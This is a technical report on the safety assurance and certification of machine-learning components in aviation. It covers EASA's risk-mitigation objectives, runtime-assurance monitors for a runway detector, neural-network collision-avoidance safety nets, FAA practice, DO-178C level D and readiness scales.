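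Other developers may often reach the same conclusion. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) warns that the differences between AI and traditional software may create safety risks that are hard to quantify. It says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve these issues without architectural mitigation, meaning protection designed into the surrounding system. EASA, by contrast, leaves the question open for each application.

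In the fifth step, the company chooses a measure, which might be a separate visibility sensor that removes the outline whenever it detects fog. The crew would then go back to their conventional landing instruments. Suppose the sensor misses fog on one foggy approach in 400. Even if the network were wrong on all of those approaches, the risk would be 1/50 × 1/400 × 1/10 = 1/200,000, or half the limit. The company would then need good evidence about the sensor rather than about the network's performance in fog. That evidence should be easier to obtain because the sensor is a conventional device with a simple task.

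The sixth step is to check whether the sensor has changed anything else. The estimate that crews miss one wrong outline in ten may no longer hold, because pilots who know that the outline disappears in fog may trust any outline that remains. If they never noticed the error, the risk would rise to 1/20,000, five times the limit. The sensor may also remove the outline in clear weather, which could distract the crew at a bad moment. At an airport without instrument guidance for landing, the crew would have less to rely on when the outline disappeared. The company has to cover these points in the safety assessment and may find that it needs a different measure or extra training for pilots.

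The company could instead remove fog from the ODD, and the data would then match the ODD much better. But aircraft would still sometimes meet fog during an approach. Under EXP-14 in Issue 01, the system must monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed, and must tell the users if they are not. EXP-16 requires procedures for acting on such a warning. The company would therefore need a fog warning anyway to satisfy the explainability objectives, and could hardly count the same warning as an additional layer. Removing the outline and returning the crew to conventional instruments goes further than a warning, and is closer to what EASA describes under SRM-02.

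### Whether a prototype can meet SRM-01

SRM-01 applies "once activities associated with all other building blocks are defined". Issue 01 and Issue 02 set the same condition, and neither explains what "defined" means in its section on safety risk mitigation. The meaning matters to a research team at technology readiness level 3 or 4, which may have planned much of the work but have few final results.

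The case for waiting is that the applicant needs evidence to judge coverage. Suppose a university group had built the runway finder to test a new type of network. The group would have no safety assessment for a particular aircraft, so it could not say how often crews would miss a wrong outline or how much risk was allowed. Its six-step analysis would be mostly guesses. Later tests might also reveal a worse problem than fog, such as the network mistaking wet runways for water. On this reading, the group would record SRM-01 as not yet applicable and make no claim under either objective. It could still discuss both objectives in its documents. SafeOPS's *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM*, which concern air traffic management, include a section on them.

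The case for starting early is that "defined" need not mean "completed". A team can define its test flights months before it makes them, and the plan alone may reveal a gap. If the team plans no flights in fog, its coverage there will be poor however well the rest of the work goes. Designers can also fit an independent sensor much more easily before they have settled the rest of the system, because it needs its own place on the aircraft, its own power supply and a connection to the display.

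The second reading fits the wording better, since EASA did not write "completed". It is still demanding, because the condition covers all the other building blocks. The group would need to have defined its activities for security, ethics and human factors, and for moving the model to the aircraft's processor. Many laboratory projects have no such plans. A group could write them for an imagined product, but its conclusions about residual risk would then depend on how realistic that product was.

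A provisional analysis therefore seems possible, but it would not meet SRM-01. The group could claim that, on stated assumptions, its existing and planned data do not support use in fog, and that a product would need independent protection or a narrower ODD. It could not claim that the residual risk is acceptable, because it lacks the evidence to show this. The group should also say which results would make it repeat the analysis. If it tested a visibility sensor on recorded approaches, it could claim under SRM-02 that the measure looks feasible, but not that it had established the measure.

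It is also safer to act on a provisional finding that a layer is necessary than on a finding that none is. If the layer proves unnecessary, the group has designed a sensor the product does not need, but designers who wrongly rule out a layer may discover they need a sensor only when there is no room left for it.

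## Which protective measures reduce the remaining risk, and which can be tested early?

Added protection usually follows a pattern called runtime assurance. A high-performance component that nobody can fully verify performs the task, and a monitor hands control to a simpler fallback if the component is about to cause harm. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces it to a 2001 publication by Sha and notes later uses in flight control and spacecraft. The monitor can be an input check, an output limit or a redundant component, and the fallback can be a conventional function or a person.

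### The runtime-assurance pattern

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of the Simplex architecture, which work in this order:

1. The primary component, such as a neural network that steers an aircraft, calculates a command.
2. A monitor compares the state of the aircraft with limits that the designers set beforehand.
3. Decision logic passes the command on if the aircraft is within the limits, and otherwise switches to the fallback.
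4. The fallback, which has been calculating its own safe command all along, takes control.

*Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes between a safe region, which contains only acceptable states, and a smaller recovery region, from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The switch to the fallback has to happen before the system leaves the recovery region. Suppose a network flies a drone that must stay above 500 feet, and the fallback needs five seconds to stop a descent of 20 feet per second. The drone could lose 100 feet in that time, so the switch has to happen by 600 feet. If the monitor checks the height once a second, the drone could lose another 20 feet between checks, so the switching height rises to 620 feet.

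This arrangement can stop an error whose cause nobody understands, because the monitor checks the drone's height rather than the network's calculations. It doesn't protect against a hazard for which nobody wrote a limit, and a faulty height sensor could defeat it. It also needs a fallback that is safe in the circumstances, since a warehouse robot can stop but an aircraft has to keep flying.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), runtime assurance is meant to limit the network's authority to situations where the safety conditions still hold. It does not make the network itself verifiable, so much of the burden of proof moves to the monitor, the decision logic and the fallback. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) explain in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that, under general industrial safety standards,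 developers may treat the learned component as not safety-related if the monitor is sufficiently independent. The monitor must then meet the integrity level originally assigned to that component. EASA is stricter and says in Issue 02 that applicants should not reduce the assurance level of any item inside the machine-learning component, at least until the industry has more experience.

The fallback may also be hard to verify, for example if it is another neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback's safety with checks while the system runs, and proves that the overall architecture is safe. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

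### Checks on operating conditions and inputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types. One type, the operational design domain (ODD) monitor, applies fixed rules to measured values such as the aircraft's position. Developers can verify these rules by ordinary methods. The monitor detects use outside the intended conditions but misses every error within them, and it can check only what the aircraft measures.

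An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. Such inputs can occur well inside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car developed to recognise traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare sign may be inside it but appear in too few training pictures for the model to learn it. Unfamiliar inputs can also come from a blurred camera, heavier fog than the designers planned for, or a software module that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit.

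The third type, which Dario and colleagues call an out-of-model-scope monitor, examines the network's internal values or its output for signs of an error. It can catch errors on pictures that look normal, but it will miss a confident error with ordinary internal values.

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a standard landing approach. It could not check the weather, because the data contained no weather records. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images.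 The third monitor rejected detections whose internal values differed from those of correct detections in training.

The table gives their results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
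|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together stopped nearly half of the errors, but mainly because they rejected 40.8% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting as many images at random would have caught 8.2%. The answers that got through were therefore only slightly more likely to be correct than before. The comparison with random rejection is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the standard approach even when the network is right. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical systems.

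The out-of-distribution monitor did better on deliberately degraded images, though its performance varied greatly. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The monitor caught almost all of these errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of all images. This amounts to switching the network off in heavy fog, which may be acceptable if such fog is rare and there is a good fallback. The monitor missed most of the errors in the lightest fog and under a medium "frosted" blur. The blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%, and the monitor caught only 6 of those 38.6 percentage points, probably because the blur left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

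### Recent results on detecting unfamiliar images

More sophisticated detectors also have trouble with difficult images. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images that people had labelled with one of the 1,000 classes in a standard image collection but that belong to none of them. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of normal images, so it raised a false alarm on the other 5%. Every combination of classifier and detector then missed at least 51% of the unfamiliar images. Among classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes, the best combination missed 64.4%.

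These images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for something else, but similar mistakes matter in aviation, where a taxiway can look much like a runway. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found that reliable detection remains unsolved even when the unfamiliar objects are very different from the normal ones. For *ICONIC-444*, they photographed over 3.1 million objects with an industrial sorting machine and tested 22 detectors on them. In one task, a network sorts 12 kinds of wheat and the detector has to identify anything else as unfamiliar, from other foods to glass and stones.

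A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for a system that takes many pictures. A camera that takes one picture a second during a three-minute approach would produce nine false alarms on average. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this delays the reaction to a real problem.

The meaning of "false positive" varies among such studies, so readers need to check it before comparing them. Rozumnyi and colleagues use the term for an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts as normal, which is a missed detection. Dario and colleagues use it for a correct answer that the monitor rejects, which is a false alarm.

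### Assurance of learned monitors

A monitor whose thresholds come from data needs assurance for much the same reasons as the network it protects. Its data can have gaps, and it can make mistakes on new inputs. Suppose the training set for a runway detector includes a few dozen foggy pictures. These might be enough for the monitor to classify fog as familiar but far too few for the network to learn to find runways in it. The monitor would then fail to warn the crew when the network missed a runway in fog.

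Whatever disrupts the network may also disrupt a monitor that uses the network's internal values. Under the strongest random noise that Dario and colleagues tested, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor, which uses those values, caught the error on only 4.7% of all images. The out-of-distribution monitor, which used only the images, caught all of the errors, but it did so by rejecting every image.

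Retraining changes the network's internal values, so developers have to rebuild and retest any monitor that depends on them. New training data may also shift the range of inputs that an out-of-distribution monitor should accept. A second learned monitor could check the first, but it would need the same kind of evidence. A conventional sensor with a fixed rule avoids this regress, which is a strong reason to use one wherever it can measure the relevant condition.

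### Limits on outputs

An output limit rejects impossible or implausible answers. For a runway detector, Dario and colleagues mention checking the outline's position and proportions, and whether an object suddenly appears or vanishes between pictures. Such checks require knowledge of the application. Limits can also apply to sequences of commands. For example, the collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cannot command a climb immediately after a strong instruction to descend.

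These limits are easy to implement and understand, and they work whatever the cause of the error. But they miss plausible errors, such as an outline around a parallel taxiway, which may have the right shape and move steadily from one picture to the next. Tighter limits catch more errors but may also reject a correct answer in an unusual situation, such as a steep approach to a short runway.

In Issue 02, EASA already asks for monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence under objectives EXP-05 to EXP-07. A monitor of this kind, such as the fog warning in the runway-finder example, may therefore not be enough on its own to count as an additional layer under SRM-02.

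### Redundant and dissimilar components

Redundancy is a standard protection against random hardware failures. A second identical computer can keep an aircraft flying if the first breaks down, but it doesn't protect against a neural network's own errors, because two copies of the same network will give the same wrong answer to the same picture. *GURU* reports a similar problem in nuclear power, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is faults shared by identical copies of software. The established defence there is to use different designs.

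Networks with different designs may still make the same errors if they are trained on the same data. Suppose two such networks are each wrong on 1% of pictures. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one picture in 10,000. But if half of each network's errors fall on the same pictures, for example because the training data lacked pictures taken in snow, both will be wrong on at least one picture in 200, or 50 times as often. Comparing their answers catches an error only when the answers differ, and networks trained on data with the same gap may well give the same wrong answer.

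Morikawa and Matsubara recommend at least three redundant components, which should either use different kinds of input or have different models, training data and development teams. Three components allow a majority vote, whereas a disagreement between two shows only that at least one is wrong. Different inputs seem the better protection where they are available. Two teams that collect pictures separately may both avoid flying in snow and so have no pictures of it, but a radio signal from the airport does not depend on camera images.

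### A collision-avoidance system with a conventional backup

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that tell pilots or unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. They look up the best advice in tables that engineers calculated in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the full tables at hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Neural networks can approximate the tables in much less space. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a set of 45 networks that takes up about 3 MB, but notes that nobody had proved the set would prevent every collision.

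*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already introduced two simplified, open-source versions for research, one that gives turning advice and one that gives climbing and descending advice. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center used both in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They trained networks on every entry in the simplified tables, then checked the networks' answers against every entry. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the correct answer in a smaller lookup table, called the safety net.

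In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest table entry. If the safety net contains that entry, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it gives the network's advice. The researchers needed no separate test set because the networks only had to reproduce a known, finite table. The input totals below are calculated from the number of networks and the inputs for each.

| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
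|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of inputs that the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a workstation | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit in the flight computer's memory and are fast enough, since ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second. The safety net corrects even a poor network's advice, but a poor network needs a larger table. For climbing and descending, the networks were wrong on about 810,000 inputs, so the safety net takes up 99% of the memory.

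The developers found all the errors beforehand, so the system does not have to detect them in flight. That makes the safety net much stronger than an ordinary monitor, but the approach works only where developers can list every input and know the right answer to each. The guarantee also covers only the entries in the table. The entries for the other aircraft's bearing are 9 degrees apart, so at a distance of 40,000 feet, rounding could shift that aircraft's assumed position sideways by about 3,100 feet. The original systems interpolate between entries instead of rounding. An earlier version of the safety net, from 2021, covered continuous regions between entries, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

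The safety net also cannot correct a wrong input. If the other aircraft reports a false position, the system will correctly look up the advice for that false position. The simplified version for turning advice assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, but the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A full version would need about a billion entries, whereas each of the present networks covers 53,792. The researchers therefore present their work as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of a product's size.

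All the measurements come from a workstation. If converting the networks for a flight processor changes some of their answers, the safety net will not include the new errors, and the developers would have to repeat the whole comparison on that processor. The comparison takes about half an hour at the workstation's speed for climbing and descending advice, so it should be practical even on a much slower computer. Until someone repeats it on the flight processor, the researchers' claim to satisfy IMP-11, which concerns the model as integrated into the component, seems premature.

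### Human supervision

A person can catch errors that no designer foresaw, provided they have enough time and another source of information. A pilot who can see the runway will notice if the outline is drawn around a road instead. In the collision-avoidance case, the pilot must assess whether the advice is safe to follow before acting on it. This check may prevent a descent towards a mountain, but a pilot who cannot see the other aircraft has little basis for judging whether "climb" is correct.

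Under EASA's human factors objectives HF-31 to HF-33 in Issue 02, when the system fails it should also diagnose the failure and inform the user, propose a solution, and help carry it out. EASA expects the system to tell the user what went wrong and why. This is feasible for a broken camera but much harder when a network has outlined the wrong object, because the system may not have detected the error.

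Supervision also depends on the other measures. A crew that receives nine false alarms on every approach will probably ignore them or switch the function off. At Level 3 of EASA's scale, there may be nobody present to supervise.

### What can be tested early

A team at technology readiness level 3 or 4 can test part of every measure in simulation.

| Measure | What simulation can test at low readiness | What has to wait |
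|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Whether the rules accept and reject the right conditions, especially near the boundary | Accuracy and delay of the aircraft's sensors (target hardware) |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Missed detections and false alarms on new, degraded or deliberately unusual inputs | The false alarm rate in service, and changes that nobody simulated (operational data) |
| Output limits | Whether the limits stop artificial errors and accept correct answers | Timing (target hardware) and rare but legitimate outputs (operational data) |
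| Redundant components | How often the components are wrong on the same inputs | Shared power, wiring and processors (target hardware), and shared errors in service (operational data) |
| Switch to a fallback | Whether the switch happens in time in a model of the aircraft | Real switching delays and aircraft response (target hardware) |
| Human supervision | Whether volunteers understand the display and alarms | Performance under normal workload and reliance over months (real operators) |

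Early tests are most useful when they include conditions that the developers left out of training. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a study of runway detection, compares networks trained only on images inside the ODD with networks also trained on images near its boundary. It also leaves one source of images at a time out of the training data, to measure how much a network depends on particular image generators. A team could test a monitor in the same way. If the monitor raises an alarm at every image from a new generator, it has probably learned the style of the old ones.

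Simulation results also help set the thresholds for a later monitor, but the team will have to recheck those thresholds on real data. Dario and colleagues left the real landing footage out of their tests because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. Their false alarm rates therefore do not show how often the same monitors would reject images from a real camera.

The fallback is a good measure to test first, because it is a conventional function that a team can test before training any network. If the aircraft cannot land safely without the network in some condition, even a perfect monitor for that condition will not solve the problem, and the team will need another fallback or a narrower operational design domain.

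## Do the requirements depend on maturity or on risk?

Approval requirements depend on risk, while maturity determines how much of the evidence a team can produce at a given stage. A landing-gear camera has to meet the same EASA objectives whether its network is a month-old prototype or a finished product, because they depend on what the camera will do in service. Research programmes use readiness scales to decide what evidence to expect and when.

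The objectives concern the component's intended use, and a laboratory prototype may be the first version of a highly critical product. Because most early projects are harmless, developers may confuse low maturity with low risk and conclude that only light requirements apply to their prototype.

### Scaling by AI level and assurance level

In Issue 02, EASA adjusts its objectives by the AI level and by the assurance level that the safety assessment assigns to the item containing the model. For each objective and assurance level, a table shows whether the objective is mandatory, mandatory with independence, or left to the applicant's discretion. Independence means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it.

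The table also marks the lowest AI sublevel at which each objective applies. A trade article by Halldale summarises 1A as assistance, 1B as assistance with decisions, 2A as cooperation between people and AI, and 2B as collaboration. A camera that only shows pilots the state of the wheels would be at 1A. If it also recommended abandoning the landing, it would probably be at 1B, and additional objectives could apply even if the network were identical.

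EASA warns that the AI level is largely independent of criticality. A network that estimates airspeed and displays it to the pilots would be Level 1A, but a wrong figure could lead them to stall the aircraft. Conversely, a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature under the crew's oversight could do little harm. An applicant therefore needs both the AI level and the criticality to know which objectives apply.

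The table includes columns for levels A and B, although EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at those levels. EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience and that means of compliance are missing. Both reasons concern the maturity of the whole field rather than of the applicant's project, so EASA would refuse even a completely finished level A network.

The exclusion is also stricter for air traffic control than for aircraft. Airborne level C and air traffic software level 2 share a column, so the same objectives apply to both. Yet EASA will consider airborne components at level C but not air traffic software at level 2, and it does not explain the difference.

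EASA told Halldale that the proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 keep both criteria. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA adds that the effort should also match the degree of reliance on the system. A tool may not need qualification (a formal check that the tool itself is trustworthy) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, a program that labels runway pictures might not need qualification if people check every label, but it would if the labels go straight into the training set. Reliance is another aspect of risk, and the program's readiness level does not affect it.

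### The FAA's approach and the Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA also begins with risk, but it works from individual applications instead of a general list of objectives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and drew on them for a 2024 roadmap. Applicants follow the existing certification process wherever it is adequate. If a machine-learning component needs something new, the FAA settles the method for that case in an Issue Paper. It wants to start with narrow, low-criticality functions, such as level D advice to pilots, and expand as confidence grows. It also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience at lower risk.

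An early test was the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a function whose errors would do little harm, since the pilots always make the decision, and the function is at level D. The company sent the FAA a white paper describing the network, its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved Issue Paper covering several of its equipment standards. The requirements for the network were not reduced, even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

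The case shows that an authority and a company can agree on a method for a neural network before a new standard exists. It was a favourable case, though, because a conventional algorithm for the same task existed. Collins could therefore presumably calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as it liked, which a team working with camera images cannot do. Cofer, one of the account's three writers, works for Collins. The account describes the agreed method but does not report how the network performed in service.

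The Collins project was low-risk, but it was not at an early stage. Collins needed a trained model, a defined ODD and test results before the FAA could evaluate anything. A team at readiness level 3 with an equally low-risk function would have had to wait until it had these too.

The FAA and EASA also differ over what the evidence should be about. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who describes the Collins application, argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, not by how they implemented it. Similarly, the FAA thinks the draft standard ED-324 emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little. The FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, confidence in its output, its sensitivity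 to changes in the input, and the completeness of the data.

This disagreement affects when early projects need to gather evidence. If an authority relies mainly on the development process, missing records from the first month can damage an application years later. The team can gather more of the evidence at the end if the authority relies mainly on tests of the finished model. Under either approach, the team would need to address the completeness of the data early.

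### Why level D is easier

Developers have a practical reason to start at level D of the software standard DO-178C. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) went through the standard's objectives one by one and concluded that a neural network can meet all the level D objectives if its developers follow a particular workflow.

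DO-178C distinguishes between high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. In the proposed workflow, engineers train the network before the software process begins, then freeze its weights and give it to the programmers as a design. The written requirements, such as "recognise lowered wheels within half a second", serve as the high-level requirements, and the network serves as the low-level ones. The programmers can write code directly from the network because it consists of simple arithmetic.

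| What DO-178C covers | Does it apply at level D? | Can a neural network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Yes | Yes, developers write them in the ordinary way |
| Tests that cover the high-level requirements | Yes | Yes, with ordinary tests and reviews |
| Traces to and from the low-level requirements | No | No, because nobody can match weights to individual functions |
| Tests that cover the low-level requirements | No | No, for the same reason |
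| Tests that run every line of code | No | Yes, but the result is almost meaningless |
| Finished code loaded on the target computer | Yes | Yes, as for any software |

Level D leaves out every objective that a network cannot meet. One other objective could have been a problem, because developers who store settings in a separate data file, which DO-178C allows, must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a short configuration table but impossible for a large set of weights, so Dmitriev and colleagues do not treat the weights as such a file.

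The result is useful to developers, but it holds because Level D has few requirements for the inside of the software. Developers can meet those requirements without a way to trace or review a neural network. The software objectives also do not cover the training pictures, because training takes place outside the software process. A developer could meet the objectives with a poor set of pictures as long as the software passed the tests of the written requirements.

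Level D also does little to help immature projects. It removes objectives about internal structure, but developers still need settled requirements, a frozen network and code on the target computer, and a laboratory project usually has none of these.

At level C, more of the difficult objectives apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) presents a level C system that recognises airport signs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites it as one of a few applications that have proved compatible with conventional processes, but describes the standard methods as insufficient above level C. EASA set the same boundary when it initially excluded levels A and B.

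### Readiness levels for machine learning

NASA's nine-level scale has no specific place for data or training. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed a version that includes both. They thought that machine-learning teams rushed from experiment to product, but that NASA's full process would be excessive for most of them. Their scale starts at 0, and each project is reviewed before it leaves a level.

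| Level | Data | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0: first principles | None required | Whether the mathematics is sound and the idea new or useful (the team's leader reviews) |
| 1: goal-oriented research | A sample, which may be synthetic | Scientific rigour (fellow researchers review) |
| 2: proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Whether the results support the earlier claims and others can reproduce them |
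| 3: system development | Similar data, with parts reserved for testing | Software practice and version control (engineers join the review) |
| 4: proof of concept | Real and representative data | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5: machine-learning capability | Similar data, in a form that more people can use | Completion of the verification planned at level 2, and draft product requirements |

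At level 6, engineers rewrite the code to product quality and check how well the model copes when conditions differ from those in development. Throughout, a short document called a TRL Card records the methods, results and ethical considerations. A system's level is that of its least mature part, so a well-tested network with an improvised data supply has a low level. Projects may also move back down the scale. Lavin and colleagues find that work at level 2 often splits, with some continuing towards an application and some returning to research.

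The scale specifies when each kind of evidence is due. Teams should start tracking versions of their code, models and data at level 1, where rough code is acceptable and full test coverage is discouraged. Real data become essential at level 4, so the runway detector that Dario and colleagues trained and tested on synthetic images would not pass a level 4 review. The numbering differs from NASA's, which puts a proof of concept at level 3 rather than level 4, so anyone claiming to have reached "level 4" needs to name the scale.

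The evidence required at each level does not depend on the consequences of failure. A music recommender and a landing aid both need representative data at level 4. Although the requirements document includes risk calculations, the scale has no equivalent of a development assurance level. A team building a landing aid could use the scale to plan when to collect data from approaches in fog, but not to work out how many approaches it needs.

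Lavin and colleagues wanted the scale to become a common language across industries, but later European air traffic research has not always used it. The HUCAN project, which finished its main results in 2025, measured maturity with ordinary technology readiness levels and a separate human readiness scale, which describes how ready a technology is for the people who will use it.

### Certification readiness and SESAR's gates

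Progress towards approval can be scored separately from technical maturity. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues report in *HUCAN*, their project's results paper, that Clean Sky, a European aviation research programme, added a Certification Readiness Level to its measures of technological and manufacturing maturity. The CONCERTO project has published a scale of this kind.

Technology readiness and certification readiness can differ widely. Suppose a runway finder performs well in test flights, but nobody recorded how the team labelled its pictures. Its technology readiness would be fairly high and its certification readiness low. Scoring certification readiness requires knowing which objectives apply, which depends on the AI level and the assurance level. Certification readiness therefore measures maturity in a way that always depends on risk. With the same evidence, a level D product might be nearly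 ready while a level C product still needs years of work.

SESAR, Europe's air traffic management research programme, takes its projects through a series of maturity stages. It requires a validation plan and a validation report, which include the safety documentation. The requirements grow most clearly in its security method, SecRAM, which covers readiness levels 2 to 8. Projects produce documents in the early stages and do most of the testing of security controls near the end. SecRAM also limits residual security risk. SESAR does not accept a high risk, and a project must justify a medium one in writing.

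EASA's security objectives have no strict limits of this kind, and EASA does not tie them to readiness levels, but it does expect early validation of AI-specific controls. A project that left all testing of these controls to readiness level 8 might therefore meet SESAR's requirements but test later than EASA expects.

### HUCAN's assessment cycle

HUCAN was a SESAR project that tried to bring certification into the design of automated air traffic systems from the start. It produced an assessment method and preliminary guidelines. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, an earlier paper from the project by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, explains why its members wanted a new method. Traditional safety assessment developed around the failure of physical parts, whereas the safety of an AI system depends on how it interacts with people, procedures and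 other equipment.

The method covers ten performance areas, including safety, security, human factors, liability, environmental sustainability and efficiency. Before each assessment, the team determines the system's level of automation, its technology and human readiness levels, and the certification objectives to consider. It then works through seven steps. The hypothetical example is a prototype that suggests a landing order for aircraft to air traffic controllers.

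1. *Set the scope and criteria.* The team decides to assess safety and human factors, and defines how often a suggestion may bring two aircraft too close together.
2. *Describe the whole operation.* This includes the controllers, the radar, the procedures and every assumption, as well as the network.
3. *Identify varying conditions.* Some are ordinary, such as a slow reply from a pilot, and others are rare, such as a radar failure.
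4. *Construct critical scenarios.* In one, the prototype suggests a small gap in a strong wind while the controller is busy with another aircraft.
5. *Assess the scenarios.* The team simulates this one many times and estimates how often the aircraft come too close.
6. *Evaluate the results together.* The team may change the design, refine the requirements and move to a higher readiness level, or decide that the assessment itself needs work.
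7. *Improve the assessment.* If the results are too uncertain, the team collects more data or builds a better model, and returns to step 5.

The team then uses the results to revise the design and repeats the cycle as the system matures. The last two steps are particularly useful for an early project because they help the team tell whether a problem lies in the design or in the assessment. For example, redesigning the prototype would be a mistake if the simulation shows close encounters only because the simulated controllers are unrealistically slow.

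HUCAN also assembled a toolbox of 15 methods. Eleven of them have a range of technology readiness levels at which they are suitable.

| Readiness levels | Methods |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Safety scanning and security scanning |
| 2 to 6 | SecRAM; diagrams of the system's functions |
| 2 to 9 | Simulation of interacting people and systems; analysis of bias, uncertainty and sensitivity |
| 3 to 6 | Failure modes and effects analysis; hazard and operability study |
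| 3 to 9 | Environmental assessment |
| 4 to 9 | AI risk management framework; fundamental rights assessment; analysis of responsibility and liability |

Of the eleven methods with a technology readiness range, only one is suitable at level 1, eight are at level 3, and all eleven are at level 4. Failure modes and effects analysis, for example, lists the ways each part could fail and the effects, so it needs at least an outline of the parts. The other four methods, such as usability testing, have only a human readiness range. Simulations with real users start latest, at human readiness level 5.

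The project's members compiled the toolbox internally, so the ranges are their own judgement. A range indicates when a method can help, not when its result is good enough for approval. Some methods cover only part of the problem. For example, HUCAN's earlier paper describes failure modes analysis as unsuitable for human performance and procedures, so a team assessing the landing-order prototype would need to combine it with another method, such as simulation.

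The toolbox contains no methods for learning assurance. Lanzi and colleagues explain that the project concentrated on other topics because others had recently developed many such methods. A team could therefore complete the cycle and learn a good deal about how its prototype would affect controllers without finding out whether its data were representative.

### The gap between SESAR and EASA

HUCAN's guidelines are based on a comparison of EASA's Issue 02 and SESAR's project handbook of December 2024. The project's members used a checklist to compare objectives, documents, participants and timing in five areas. They considered only EASA's objectives, not the detailed specifications and means of compliance, because they regard those as EASA's responsibility.

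| Area | EASA's emphasis | SESAR's emphasis | HUCAN's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational concept | How users interact with the AI, and the explanations they need | How the system fits into air traffic management | Describe the ODD in SESAR's existing documents |
| Safety | Guidance specific to AI, with measures chosen by the developer | Practical tools and fixed performance indicators | Develop shared safety indicators for AI |
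| Security | Threats to the AI and its data that affect safety | Wider threats, including economic and environmental effects | Add AI threats to SecRAM and propose it as a means of compliance |
| Ethics | The system that needs approval | The conduct of the research project | Write guidance specific to aviation |
| Human factors | Objectives without standard assessment methods | Structured methods linked to readiness levels | Add measures of trust and human–AI teaming |

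Much of what a SESAR project already does could therefore count towards EASA's trustworthiness analysis and human factors objectives. But Lanzi and colleagues found that learning assurance does not appear to have a direct counterpart in SESAR.

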